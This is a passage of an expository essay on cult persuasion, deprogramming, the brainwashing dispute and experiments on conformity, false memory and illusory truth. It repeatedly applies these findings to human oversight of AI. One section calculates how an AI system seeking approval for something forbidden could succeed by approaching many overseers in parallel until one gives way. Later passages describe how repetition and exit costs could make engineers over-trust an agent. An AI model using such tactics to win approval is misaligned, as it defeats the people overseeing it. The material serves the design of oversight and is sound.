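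The prisoners in Korea who really embraced their captors' ideas may also have been somewhat sympathetic to them beforehand. Hinkle and Wolff reached this conclusion in a 1956 review, which Anthony and Robbins cite.

Needs and ideals cannot fully explain who joins, because far too many people have them. Barker complains that anyone who has read the sociological literature might wonder why all young adults are not in a cult. Among Galanter's guests, those who dropped out late had grown about as close to the group as those who joined, and had accepted much of its creed, but they had stronger ties to people outside. This suggests that outside ties made the difference at that stage, though the evidence is tentative because only nine guests joined. The finding fits the prison camps, where old friendships protected soldiers and the captors worked hardest to break those friendships up.

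Barker describes how a member experiences isolation, using the case of a woman she calls Amy. Amy came across a different movement through yoga classes, liked its mixture of meditation and relief work, and moved in. The group separated her from her family and old friends. If two members grew too close, the leaders might send them to different parts of the world. Everyone around her seemed to accept whatever the leader taught, so she had nobody to compare doubts with, and when she voiced one she was told not to intellectualise. After a spell at a remote training centre, where she endured fasting, exhaustion and sexual abuse, she took part in an attempted hijacking for a guru who almost certainly did not know she existed.

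Amy never quite lost her private judgment. Part of her always disliked the guru, whom she had found very ugly at first sight. She later went to prison. Barker, who has known her for ten years, says she is now an exemplary citizen.

### Why people leave

More than half of the Londoners who joined the Unification Church and stayed more than a week had left within two years. Most left without the help of deprogrammers, whom some families hired to argue members out of their beliefs, often after abducting them. Barker found a quarter of a century later that even among the first cohort born to members, the vast majority had given up their parents' religion.

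The sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had left three such movements for *Leaving Cults* (1987), and compared them with people who had stayed. Members tended to leave when they had more contact with the outside world, when they formed a close relationship that the leaders did not control, when the group's plans to change the world failed, or when leaders broke their own rules. The first two reasons explain why Amy's movement moved friends apart. In the other two cases, members judged the group by its results and its leaders' conduct, which suggests they had kept some ability to judge it while living by its teachings.

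Commitment also weakens with age. People who had happily gone on missions thousands of miles from home at 20 were less willing once they had spouses and children. By the mid-1980s, some middle-ranking members of the Unification Church were circulating critical newsletters.

High turnover means that conversion in the strict sense, a change that outlasts the pressure, was rare. Joining could still be harmful, since a member who leaves after two years has lost those years. The average departure rate is also a poor guide to the minority who stay for decades. Leaving gets harder for them as they give up savings, careers and friends, and the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki has built a theory of brainwashing around these exit costs.

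### Belief after a failed prediction

One famous study appears to show that even contrary events cannot make committed believers give up a belief. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that aliens had warned her of a flood on 21 December and would rescue her followers by flying saucer. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined her group, posing as believers. Their book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that when neither the saucers nor the flood arrived, the believers became more convinced and began seriously seeking converts for the first time. The book helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people try to reduce the discomfort they feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done.

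The researchers' notes, which became available only recently, contradict the book. Kelly (2025) shows in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* that the group had been seeking converts for months before the date. Martin's follower Charles Laughead, a doctor, had sent out announcements and published the prophecy in a magazine, and members had pressed it on visiting teenagers. The group broke up soon after the date. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up, and she never defended the prediction in the 24 volumes of her later teachings.

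The psychologists had also helped sustain the belief. Martin's followers regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the saucers failed to come, he criticised Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Laughead replied that he had given up nearly everything and "can't afford to doubt". Riecken went back in and declared that his doubts had gone. Kelly writes that Martin brightened and only then produced the message that the group's goodness had called off the flood. That message became the book's main example of belief surviving disproof.

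Other observers strengthened the belief too. One got into the group by inventing a dream in which a shining man saved her from a flood, and she emphasized the flood when she saw how much it impressed members. She also faked written messages from aliens. Martin took her arrival as independent confirmation of the prophecy. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their paid observers made up about a third of the group. The believers were checking their beliefs against other people's, which is usually sensible, but many of those people were only pretending to believe.

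Kelly says that Martin recanted, which is a little strong. Martin's remark to the magazine reads more like a reinterpretation than an admission of error, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted instead. Both went on believing in messages from space. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that their commitment to UFOs had actually deepened, and that the study's flaws undermine the idea of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly thinks. The group gave up a dated prediction that anyone could check, but its leading members kept a general outlook that no single event could test, so their commitment could still have deepened.

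Researchers who followed a Pentecostal group and a Baha'i group past the dates of their failed prophecies also did not find the surge of conviction that Festinger's team had described, and the Baha'i group shrank. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, disputes the conclusion of some scholars of religion that movements usually survive a failed prophecy. Kelly argues that surviving groups are easier to find and study than groups that vanish, and that even among the published cases the most common outcome is the end of the group. Groups that based their date on a widely accepted authority such as the Bible did better than those that relied on one person's revelations.

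### Jonestown

The Peoples Temple is the usual example of how far such control can go. Its leader, the American minister Jim Jones, had moved many of his followers to Jonestown, a settlement in the jungle of Guyana. In November 1978, gunmen killed Leo Ryan, a US congressman who had come to investigate. A few hours later, Jones and more than 900 of his followers were dead, most of them from cyanide.

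This was only partly a mass suicide. Barker notes that nearly 300 of the dead were under 17, and that the babies died first, when people squirted poison down their throats with syringes. That leaves about 600 adults who might have had a choice, and several of them were shot dead as they tried to escape. The community had rehearsed the ritual several times, so its members were used to obeying this order and surviving it. By the time the adults' turn came, they had seen that the poison was real, but parents had also just watched their children die. They were deep in the jungle, with nobody outside the community to turn to.

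Some of Jonestown's members probably believed in what they were doing. We can't know how many did, because belief, habit, grief and fear of the guns would all have led to the same act, and almost nobody survived to explain it. Jonestown is still good evidence that isolation and practice can bring a whole community to a fatal act.

Barker suggests that more than a thousand new groups, broadly defined, may have formed since the Second World War, and Anthony and Robbins say that only a tiny proportion of such movements have been involved in violence. Outsiders were bad at predicting which ones would be. Before 1978, anti-cult groups had not written about the People's Temple at all.

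### Many targets and one success

A 4% success rate yields 40 committed members for every 1,000 guests. That is poor for a movement that hopes to convert the world, but it may be more than enough for a persuader who needs to convince only one person.

Suppose an AI system seeks approval for something it should not do, and any one of several overseers can grant it. If each overseer gives way with probability *p*, independently of the others, then at least one of *n* overseers gives way with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.04 and 50 overseers, this is about 87%. With 17 overseers, it is about 50%. The table repeats the calculation for lower rates, including the 1 in 200 that Iannaccone gives as an upper limit for visitors to a Unification centre.

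| Chance that each person gives way | 10 people | 50 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 34% | 87% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 63% |

These rates are only illustrations, because joining a religion full-time is a much bigger step than approving a request. The table is also based on the assumption that overseers give way independently of each other. Overseers with the same training may fall for the same argument, which would make it less likely than the table shows that at least one gives way, but more likely that several give way together.

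Each attempt took up Church members' time, since every guest needed a companion for the whole weekend. An AI system can hold thousands of conversations at once, so it can try every overseer without knowing in advance which is the one in 25. The table leaves out repeated attempts on the same person, which would raise the chances further.

Requiring a second approval helps much less than one might expect if the system can choose whom to ask. If each of 50 overseers has a 4% chance of giving way, the chance that at least two do is still about 60%. If the company instead assigns two overseers to each request and the system cannot ask anyone else, the chance that both give way falls to 0.04 × 0.04, or about 1 in 600.

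## Former members, deprogramming and the dispute over brainwashing

Parents who thought that a religious movement had brainwashed their child often looked for someone who could undo it. Ted Patrick, who worked on community relations for the governor of California, began doing this after members of a movement called the Children of God tried to recruit his son and nephew. He seized members and argued with them until they renounced the group, and in 1971 he coined the word "deprogramming" for this practice. Deprogramming was itself sustained persuasion, so its results are some evidence of how firmly people hold beliefs that a group has given them. Members whom it persuaded also became leading witnesses in the dispute over whether brainwashing exists.

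### What happened in a deprogramming

*Exit Counseling and the Decline of Deprogramming* (Kent and Szimhart, 2002) describes four ways deprogrammers used force. They bundled the member into a car, held him somewhere against his will, restrained him if he fought or tried to escape, and sometimes insulted his religion to provoke a reaction. Szimhart had been a deprogrammer himself, and he and Kent think sociologists exaggerated the violence. Some of the worst descriptions came from a forged manual that circulated in 1976 and 1977 and recommended withholding food and sleep, stripping captives and having sex with them. The American Civil Liberties Union received it as a factual account shortly before condemning deprogramming. Papers the FBI seized from the Church of Scientology later pointed to Scientology as the source.

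The psychologist Steve Dubrow-Eichel observed one deprogramming closely and taped most of it. In *Deprogramming* (1989), he calls the member Ken Butler. Ken was 22 and had been a full-time Hare Krishna devotee for three years. In April 1984 he visited his aunt in Philadelphia. As he walked out onto the street, a car pulled up with his mother and a team of deprogrammers inside. He refused twice to get in, then got in after four men got out. On the drive he switched between rage and insisting that he already had doubts and was thinking of moving out of the temple anyway. He asked whether he could end the deprogramming by eating meat or having sex with a woman, both of which his religion forbade.

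They took him to the home of a couple whose own son had gone through deprogramming. The team told Ken that he could eat and sleep as much as he liked, that they would show him documents the movement might have kept from him, and that he could go back after a week if he still believed. The team's leader thought that keeping such promises taught a member to trust the deprogrammers. A guard sat outside the bedroom. By the first evening Ken had agreed to stay and listen for at least a day. Dubrow-Eichel counts him as a volunteer from then on, which seems to overstate how freely he stayed.

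The rest of the deprogramming was mostly conversation, and Ken made about a third of all the statements in the parts of the tapes that Dubrow-Eichel transcribed. Two of the deprogrammers were former Krishna devotees, and they talked about their own time in the movement. Once Ken was at ease with the team, they all moved on to the differences between what the movement taught and what it did. On the second day he asked them to cut off his *sika*, the lock of hair that marks an initiated devotee. The talks went on for three more days. This is only one case, and a successful one, and Dubrow-Eichel, who observed it, had counselled former cult members for years and strongly opposed such groups.

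Dubrow-Eichel also describes a study in which a sociologist named Kim interviewed 17 deprogrammed people and concluded that deprogramming worked much like the Chinese prisons that Schein had studied. The deprogrammers first unsettled the member's existing view of the world, then supplied a new one, then rewarded him for holding it. Deprogrammers replied that they refuted beliefs without installing new ones. Ken's team leader, for example, said he was not trying to make a vegetarian eat meat. But deprogrammers often did want members to adopt the belief that cults use mind control.

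### Exit counselling

By the 1990s exit counselling, which drops the abduction, had replaced deprogramming in North America. In the process Kent and Szimhart describe, a relative contacts a counsellor, who may spend two days or more teaching the family about the group and about methods of influence. The family then has to persuade the member to come to a meeting. If he agrees, the counsellor goes through books, videos and internal documents with him for three or four days, often with the help of a former member of the same group. He can walk out at any time, and the team accepts his decision if he chooses to stay in the group.

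The member may not be told about the counselling at first. Some families announce the meeting only shortly before the counsellors arrive. Some counsellors get to know the member "casually" at a social event and steer the conversation towards his group. The Moonies recruited people for the camp at Booneville in a similar way.

The sociologist David Bromley, a prominent sceptic about brainwashing, found that deprogrammers in the 1970s and early 1980s were already discovering that they could often do just as well without force. If so, force mainly served to get members into the room, where deprogrammers persuaded them by talking. Lawsuits hastened the move away from force. In 1991 the deprogrammer Rick Ross failed to convert Jason Scott, a young member of a Pentecostal church, and Scott sued. The jury also held the Cult Awareness Network liable, because one of its volunteers had referred Scott's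 mother to Ross. The judgment bankrupted the network, and a coalition that included several groups the network had campaigned against bought the right to its name.

### How often deprogramming worked

Deprogrammers put their own success rate at 75% to 85%, but researchers' figures are lower. Michael Langone, a psychologist at the American Family Foundation, an organisation critical of cults, surveyed parents in 1982. Langone (2005) recalls that his survey and Bromley's study of the Unification Church both found that about 60% of deprogrammed members left.

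Langone printed his questionnaire in a newspaper for people worried about cults. About 1,500 parents of members received it and 94 replied. Deprogrammers had abducted the children of 62 of these parents, and the average deprogramming took eight and a half days. Of the 62 deprogrammings, 39 (63%) succeeded, meaning that the child did not go back to the group. Another 6 children went back but later left by themselves, so at most 45 (73%) could be counted as successes. Dubrow-Eichel and two colleagues counted 10 successes in 15 cases, some of which were exit counselling.

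None of these figures measures how many people left *because* of the deprogramming. About 30 members in Langone's survey had not been abducted, and at least 16 of them had also left by the time their parents replied. The two groups are not really comparable, since parents may have paid for abductions in the hardest cases, or acted when a child was already wavering. Langone suspected that some deprogrammers had abducted people who were about to leave anyway, and Ken may have been one of those people.

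Length of membership probably affects the result of a deprogramming. Ungerleider and Wellisch (1979), in *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming*, compared four groups, including some people who had left after a deprogramming and some who had gone back. The groups differed in length of membership, but also in how strongly they had resisted and whether their parents were still married. Kent and Szimhart write that the quick methods that worked on young recruits in the 1970s became less likely to work as members accumulated ten or twenty years in their groups. In Langone's survey, people who had left had spent an average of 28 months in their group, while those still inside had spent 82. Much of that gap would appear even if long membership had no effect, because those who stay keep adding months.

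A failed deprogramming could make things worse. Many groups had warned their members to expect persecution, so an abduction seemed to prove their leaders right, and members who escaped returned as heroes.

### What former members say about why they believed

How former members explain their past belief in a group depends heavily on how they left it.

Stuart Wright asked the 45 people in his study, who had all left on their own, which of four answers described how they now felt about their time in the group: "indifferent", "angry", "duped or brainwashed", or "wiser for the experience". Two-thirds chose "wiser", and only four people (9%) chose "duped or brainwashed". A few of those who chose "wiser" meant that they had salvaged something from what they now saw as a mistake.

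Wright's study had no deprogrammed people for comparison, but one by the psychologist Trudy Solomon did. Melton summarises the results in *Brainwashing and the Cults*, his 1999 introduction to the sceptics' main papers. Former members of the Unification Church thought worse of it if they had been removed by force, and also if they had more contact afterwards with anti-cult organisations. James Lewis and David Bromley then compared former members who had left with no counselling, with voluntary counselling or after a forced deprogramming. The last group had far more psychological symptoms than the other two.

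Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, two writers who believed in mind control, had reported the reverse. In their survey of more than 400 former members of 48 groups, deprogrammed people said they had needed 14 months to recover and the others 24. Critics noted that most of the respondents came from circles close to the anti-cult movement. People who left on their own and still sought out such circles may have been struggling unusually hard, which would make deprogramming look good by comparison. Lewis and Bromley's result is open to a similar doubt, because families may have been quicker to abduct a child who already seemed unwell.

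At least two things could explain why deprogrammed people so often say that they were brainwashed. One is that their deprogrammers told them so, and accepting it often counted as success. The other is that the people whom families had to abduct may really have been under tighter control than those who walked out. Nobody assigned members at random to one way of leaving or the other, so these studies can't settle which explanation is right. The first surely accounts for some of the difference, since people who spend a week hearing about mind control from a sympathetic team are likely to use its vocabulary afterwards. But those who left alone also had a motive for their answer, because it is more comfortable to say that three lost years made them "wiser for the experience" than to say that they were fooled.

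Current members are no more reliable. When Dubrow-Eichel attended a Unification Church course as a student, trainers encouraged him to exaggerate his past sins. Several of his later clients admitted that, while they were members, they had exaggerated to researchers how bad their lives had been before joining. At least two said their leaders had told them to answer a sociologist's advertisement for *former* members, and to lie.

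Zablocki, the exit-cost theorist, tested former members' reliability more directly. According to Kent and Lindquist's *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology* (2019), he compared 176 believers, 105 people who had left and 109 members of non-religious communes, and found that those who had left answered no less consistently than the others. Kent and Lindquist take this as evidence that former members' accounts are valid as well as reliable. The finding is good evidence against dismissing their testimony, but people can consistently give a wrong explanation, especially one they have told many times.

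It seems best to trust former members on what happened, such as who slept where, what the lectures said and who opened the mail, but to be much more careful about what they say caused their beliefs. The same caution would apply if a manager asked an engineer why she came to trust a coding agent. She could probably list what it had shown her, but her account of which part convinced her might be strongly influenced by whoever last discussed it with her, which could be the agent.

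### The case against brainwashing

The sceptics mostly criticised Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist in Berkeley who had worked with Schein on the Korean prisoners. By the late 1980s she had given evidence in more than thirty lawsuits, usually for former members suing their groups. She argued that the movements used social and psychological techniques to take away their members' free will, without needing physical force.

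Thomas Robbins and Dick Anthony objected in 1980 that she had taken a theory based on prisoners and applied it to people who were free to leave. The captives Schein studied had to listen in order to survive, and he had written that "the coercive element in coercive persuasion is paramount". A Moonie could go home, and most did. Psychological pressure alone may still work, but studies of prisoners cannot show that it does, so the claim needs separate evidence.

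Singer drew her evidence from the people she treated, and she acknowledged that most of them had come to her after a deprogramming. Melton estimates that former members with ties to the anti-cult movement, most of them deprogrammed, made up only 10% to 15% of everyone who had left. A therapist who sees only that group will hear many accounts of mind control. Perry London, a psychologist at Rutgers University, searched fifteen years of articles from 1,400 journals and found no empirical study that supported Singer's theory.

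Robbins and Anthony also argued that "free will" is a philosophical assumption and that no observation could show whether a convert has it. If a member says that she chose freely, a believer in brainwashing can reply that a brainwashed person would say the same. If she leaves, he can say that she broke free. The theory fits both outcomes, so it can't predict which will happen.

James Richardson and other sceptics regarded the idea of brainwashing as an ideological weapon, which in their view explained why it spread so widely even so. It let parents blame the group for their child's choice, excused former members from responsibility for what they had done, and gave deprogrammers a defence against kidnapping charges. Shupe and colleagues, in *Deprogramming The New Exorcism*, compared deprogramming to casting out demons. Anthony, in *The Fact Pattern Behind the Deprogramming Controversy*, complained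 that the anti-cult movement treated converts as if they had no motives of their own. These are good reasons to be suspicious of the idea, although a claim can suit people's interests and still be true.

The sceptics overstated their case in places. According to Melton's summary, Anthony held that none of the people Lifton and Schein studied had really converted, and that they had only acted as if they were influenced because they feared violence. That is hard to reconcile with Schein's account of released prisoners who still insisted they had been guilty after returning home to hostile neighbours. Some sceptics also had a personal stake. Anthony was a devotee of the Indian spiritual teacher Meher Baba, and Robbins had been involved in the same movement. Among the scholars who defend the idea of brainwashing, Janja Lalich and Alexandra Stein had each spent years in a political cult.

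### Why members stay

Zablocki tried to save the brainwashing theory by using it to explain why some members stay. He gave up the claim that groups use brainwashing to recruit, which Barker's counts in London had made very hard to defend. On his account, a group puts a committed member through a long period of stress and disorientation and offers its ideology as the way out. If this works, she reorganises her identity around the group and so has more to lose by leaving (a higher "exit cost").

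Zablocki is more interested in how leaving would affect a member psychologically than in the savings, career and friends she has given up. A person who has rebuilt her identity around a group may feel that leaving would destroy her, even if she is free to go and has noticed that the leader lies. Charles Laughead was in this position on the night the flying saucers failed to come, when he said that he couldn't afford to doubt. Zablocki insists that this does not involve overthrowing free will. The member still weighs her options, but leaving has become extremely hard to choose.

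This version of the theory withstands the sceptics' favourite argument. If a group recruits by ordinary means and raises exit costs only for a core of members, most guests will refuse to join and most recruits will soon leave, as Barker found. The theory also predicts that people become less likely to leave the longer they stay. Departures from the Unification Church in London seem to have slowed after the first year, but that would happen even if nobody's exit costs changed. Suppose a group has 1,000 members. Half are restless and have a 60% chance of leaving in any year, and half are settled and have a 10% chance. About 35% of the members would leave in the first year, but only about 25% of those remaining would leave in the second, because most of the restless members would already have gone.

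| | Restless members | Settled members | Share of all members who leave that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year 1 | 500 | 500 | 35% |
| Start of year 2 | 200 | 450 | 25% |
| Start of year 3 | 80 | 405 | 18% |

The departure rate halves in two years because the restless members leave first, although no individual has become more attached to the group. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and measure what each thinks she would lose by leaving. Melton said in 1999 that Zablocki had not yet published data to support his theory.

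Stephen Kent applied a similar idea to the Rehabilitation Project Force, a programme that Scientology runs for staff members who have fallen out of favour. He argued that its purpose was to retain people, and he reserved the word "brainwashing" for programmes that combine confinement and physical coercion with humiliation, forced confessions and intense study of doctrine. Requiring confinement meets the sceptics' main objection, but the theory then no longer covers the typical Moonie. The sociologist Lorne Dawson accused Kent of prejudice and of relying on hostile former members. Kent replied that he had also used court records and Scientology's own documents, and that none of the former members he interviewed had been through deprogramming or exit counselling. Lindquist, writing with Kent, sides with him, so that support is not independent.

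The losses that make it hard to leave a group matter to oversight, even if the word "brainwashing" does not. An engineer who has approved an agent's changes for a year, and defended them to colleagues, has something to lose by concluding that the changes were unsafe. Each new approval gives the engineer a little more to lose. This can happen even if the agent has never said anything misleading.

### Did the critics attack a caricature?

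Langone complained that sociologists seldom quoted the psychologists they were criticising, and that they attacked the robot-like victim described in popular books when most clinicians described something milder. Singer's published articles partly support him. In 1979 she wrote of pressures that narrow attention, limit relationships and devalue reasoning, a description many sociologists could have accepted. But the critics had not invented the extreme version. Anthony collected Singer's court testimony and found that she claimed there that groups had overpowered their members' will and gained almost total control. Lawyers seeking millions of dollars needed that stronger claim, because a jury is unlikely to award damages for ordinary persuasion.

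Part of the confusion comes from the word "brainwashing" itself. Bromley complained that writers used it for a group's structure, a process, the leaders' intentions and the effect on members, often without saying which. Kent and Lindquist suggest separating the programme from its effect, since a group can run a brainwashing programme that fails. The camps in Korea are a good example of such a failure.

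### What the psychologists and the courts decided

People on both sides often cite two official decisions as if they had settled the question, but both were narrower than that.

In 1983 the American Psychological Association set up a task force on "deceptive and indirect" methods of persuasion, chaired by Singer. Before the task force had finished, the association joined a legal brief in a case against the Unification Church. The brief argued that the theory of brainwashing had no scientific backing. Members of the task force protested that the association was prejudging their work, and the association withdrew its name from the brief. On 11 May 1987, the association's Board of Social and Ethical Responsibility rejected the task force's draft report in a memorandum, saying that it "lacks the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach necessary for the APA imprimatur". The board also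 warned the members not to suggest that the association supported their views.

The board rejected a report but said in its memorandum that it did not have enough information to take a position on Singer's theory. Melton goes beyond this by presenting the memorandum as a further statement of a scholarly consensus against the theory.

Stephen Fishman, a former Scientologist, was tried for mail fraud in a federal court in California (*United States v. Fishman*). He pleaded insanity and said that Scientology had brainwashed him. His lawyers wanted Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe to testify. In 1990 the judge refused to let them present their theory of how religious cults persuade people, ruling that it was "not sufficiently established to be admitted as evidence in federal law courts". He called Singer and Ofshe respected members of their fields. He had to decide only whether enough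 scientists accepted the theory for a jury to hear it, not whether it was true, and he did not rule on whether Scientology had influenced Fishman.

The ruling still had large effects. Other courts excluded similar testimony, and former members found it much harder to sue. Deprogrammers lost a defence that had persuaded juries to acquit several of them, namely that kidnapping was a lesser evil than leaving someone in a destructive cult. Szimhart himself went free after such a trial in Idaho in 1993. Parents had already lost a legal route to deprogramming. In the mid-1970s they could often get a court order for temporary custody of an adult child, until a Californian appeal court threw out five such orders in *Katz v. Superior Court* in 1977.

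Psychiatrists have not dropped the idea of brainwashing altogether. The DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, includes among the dissociative disorders lasting changes of identity after "prolonged and intense coercive persuasion", and gives recruitment by cults as one example, alongside torture and political imprisonment. The entry describes a condition that some people suffer, without implying that any technique reliably produces it.

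### Where the two sides agree

By the end of the 1990s the two sides were closer than their language suggested. Langone had accepted that many groups labelled "cults" do not practise thought reform, and that a single group may practise it in one city but not in another. Barker, whose counts are the sceptics' best evidence, later interviewed a convicted terrorist whom a group had groomed to be a suicide bomber. Barker concluded that social pressures had controlled the woman's mind to "an almost irresistible and irreversible degree". Zablocki wrote that brainwashed people are unfree only in the sense that everyone is, constrained by society and culture. The two sides still disagree about whether the extreme cases need a special theory or are just a great deal of ordinary influence applied at once.

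Both sides also accept that most people resist or recover, but that some do not. Neither takes a person's sincerity as proof that she reached a belief by good reasoning. Critics of cults discount what current members say, sceptics of brainwashing discount what deprogrammed members say, and both have good reason to.

They also agree that whom a person can talk to matters a great deal. Dubrow-Eichel learned this in 1975, when he spent a week at the Unification Church's seminary in Barrytown, New York, for a student research project. He already knew and opposed the doctrine, and he loathed the Church's politics, but after two days he was doubting beliefs he had held since he was thirteen. Guests were supposed to confide only in the "buddies" the Church assigned them, but he slipped out of the dormitory at night to smoke and met four other guests doing the same. They compared their doubts, and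 two days later they openly refused to go along with the buddy system. He attributes his own escape to luck and cigarettes. As far as he knows, none of the five joined, although one had a psychotic breakdown during the week and later spent time in hospital.

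## Laboratory studies of pressure on perception, memory and belief

Dubrow-Eichel could not know whether he would have given in at Barrytown without the four other smokers. An experimenter can answer this kind of question by giving some people an ally and others none. In such experiments, the persuasion usually comes from a stranger or a written message.

### Saying what one sees

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked groups of male students to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one of the students in each group were working for him, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The real subject spoke second to last. The task was easy, and people who judged the lines without hearing anyone else made mistakes less than 1% of the time.

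Subjects who answered in front of the group were wrong 36.8% of the time. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) reports that 29 of the 123 subjects never gave in and 6 gave in every time. A review of 20 textbooks, described in The Psychologist, found that 16 mentioned that three-quarters of the subjects yielded at least once, but none mentioned that 95% defied the majority at least once.

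According to Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment*, a single ally who dissented from the majority cut yielding by about 80%. But in versions described in Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2016), the ally later joined the majority and yielding rose back to about a third. An engineer whose colleague objects to a change and then drops the objection may be almost as vulnerable to pressure as if nobody had objected.

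Asch also tested how much of the yielding was only compliance. He had 14 subjects arrive "late", so they wrote their answers down while everyone else spoke. Their error rate was 12.5%, about a third of the usual rate, and they never followed the majority in its most extreme mistakes. Most of the public yielding therefore seems to have been compliance. Some of the written errors may have been too, since all but one of these subjects assumed the experimenter would compare their answers with the group's.

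Asch tripled the number of wrong majority answers to 36 in one version of his experiment, the version most relevant to a persuader who never tires. The 19 subjects made an average of 4.1 errors in the first dozen, 4.7 in the second and 4.8 in the third, a difference small enough to be chance. Those who were independent at the start mostly stayed independent. This is encouraging, but the majority only repeated itself, without giving reasons or changing its approach.

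The basic result has held up. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment with 202 Swiss students and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when students were paid one franc for each correct answer. Larger rewards might help more, but perhaps only on easy tasks. Franzen and Mader also describe an experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues in which 90 people answered questions as eyewitnesses after hearing two others answer wrongly. A reward for accuracy roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. This makes sense, because someone who badly wants the right answer but can't see it has good reason to copy others. If the same is true of overseers, raising the stakes would make them more careful about what they can see for themselves but more dependent on the AI system for everything else.

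### Remembering what happened

Asch's subjects could look at the lines again before they answered, but people can't check a memory by looking at the event again. In 1995 Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people four short stories about their childhoods. Three came from relatives, and the researchers invented the fourth, about getting lost in a shopping mall at around age five. After two interviews, about 25% seemed to remember the invented event at least in part.

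Psychologists still argue about how many participants in the "lost in the mall" experiments formed a memory of the suggested event. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) reviews the dispute. In 2023 Murphy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 123 people. Trained coders judged that 35% had a false memory, but only 8% had a full one. By the participants' own account, the suggestion changed what they believed about their past far more often than it gave them a memory. When asked, 14% said they remembered getting lost, and another 52% believed it had happened but could not remember it.

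Andrews and Brewin then searched the transcripts for six details of the invented story, such as crying or an elderly woman who helped. The 43 people with supposed false memories recalled an average of 1.5 of the six, even counting uncertain or altered versions. About half of the 43 also described other occasions when they may really have been lost, which a parent could have forgotten. Andrews and Brewin concluded that the true rate might be as low as 4%, or about five people. Murphy and Greene replied that the list was arbitrary, since it included the child's age, which nobody with a full memory had mentioned. Loftus's colleagues added that genuine memories are also full of mistakes and material from other events.

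The participants' own figure of 14% is probably the most useful one for oversight, because an overseer will act on what she thinks she remembers. That figure may still include a few people who really were lost. Other people would be worse judges of her memory than she is. When Murphy's team showed the transcripts to about 1,000 mock jurors, the jurors took the false stories for memories 39% of the time.

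Shaw and Porter reported that 70% of the students they questioned about an invented crime from their teenage years came to remember committing it. Wade and colleagues recoded the interviews by stricter standards and got 26% to 30%. Many of the others had accepted that the crime must have happened, or had pictured it, without claiming to remember it.

Repetition affected memory more than it affected judgments of line length in Asch's experiments. In one experiment that Drouin and colleagues describe, none of 51 students recalled an invented event, such as spilling punch on a bride's parents, at the first interview. About 18% did at the second and 25% at the third. The interviewers had encouraged them to keep thinking about the event, and by the third interview some had probably mistaken what they had imagined for a memory.

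Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel tested students' memory of the previous minute in a 1996 experiment on false confession. The students typed letters that someone read aloud, after a warning that pressing the ALT key would crash the computer. The computer crashed anyway, and the experimenter accused them of pressing the key. None of them had, but 69% signed a confession. Afterwards, 28% told someone they thought was unconnected with the experiment that they had pressed the key, and 9% made up details of how they had done it.

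The accusation was most effective when the students had to type fast and a false witness said she had seen them hit the key. All of these students signed a confession and 65% believed they were guilty. When the students typed slowly and there was no witness, 35% signed and none believed it. Anyone can brush a key without noticing, so the fast typists had little reason to trust their memory over a witness.

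People can be much surer about a deliberate act. Melissa Russano and colleagues accused students of helping someone cheat on a logic problem. Only 6% of the innocent students confessed under plain questioning, but 43% did when the interrogator played the matter down and offered a deal. They presumably knew they had not helped, and signed to get out of trouble. Neither experiment resembles a Peking prison, but together they suggest that the civilians who still called themselves spies had reinterpreted what they did rather than forgotten it. Likewise, an engineer should be able to trust her memory that she never approved a change, but perhaps not her memory of whether she read a particular line of it.

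### Facts people already know

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for small studies with weak results that appeared to be missing, it estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 60% of the time.

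The usual explanation is that people find a familiar statement easier to process and mistake this ease for a sign of truth. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) found that repeating claims such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" raised their truth ratings even among people who knew the correct answer. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* extends the finding to a subject on which people already had a view.

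Knowledge seems to reduce the effect of repetition somewhat. In *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025), 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and absurd ones. Repetition raised belief by 0.37 standard deviations for the true statements, 0.25 for the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for the absurd ones. The results fitted a model in which people consult their knowledge first and rely on familiarity only if that fails. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019), in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, had argued that plausibility makes no difference. But the disagreement is about the size of a small effect, and a slightly higher rating for a false claim does not mean that people have forgotten the correct answer.

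A persuader gains from continuing to repeat a claim, but less each time. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people statements up to 27 times. Truth ratings kept rising, with the largest increase at the second encounter.

People seem best protected when they judge whether a statement is true the first time they encounter it. Ye and colleagues found that repetition had an effect of only 0.10 in studies where people did this, compared with 0.47 where they just read or heard the statements. This protection may fade after about two days. General warnings that some statements might be false made no clear difference. Telling people which statements were false worked much better, and could even make them rate a repeated falsehood as less true than a new one, though only a few studies tested each way of telling them. An engineer who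 asks "is this true?" the first time the agent makes a claim is therefore probably better protected than one who has only taken a training course on misleading AI.

### Reasons for one's own choices

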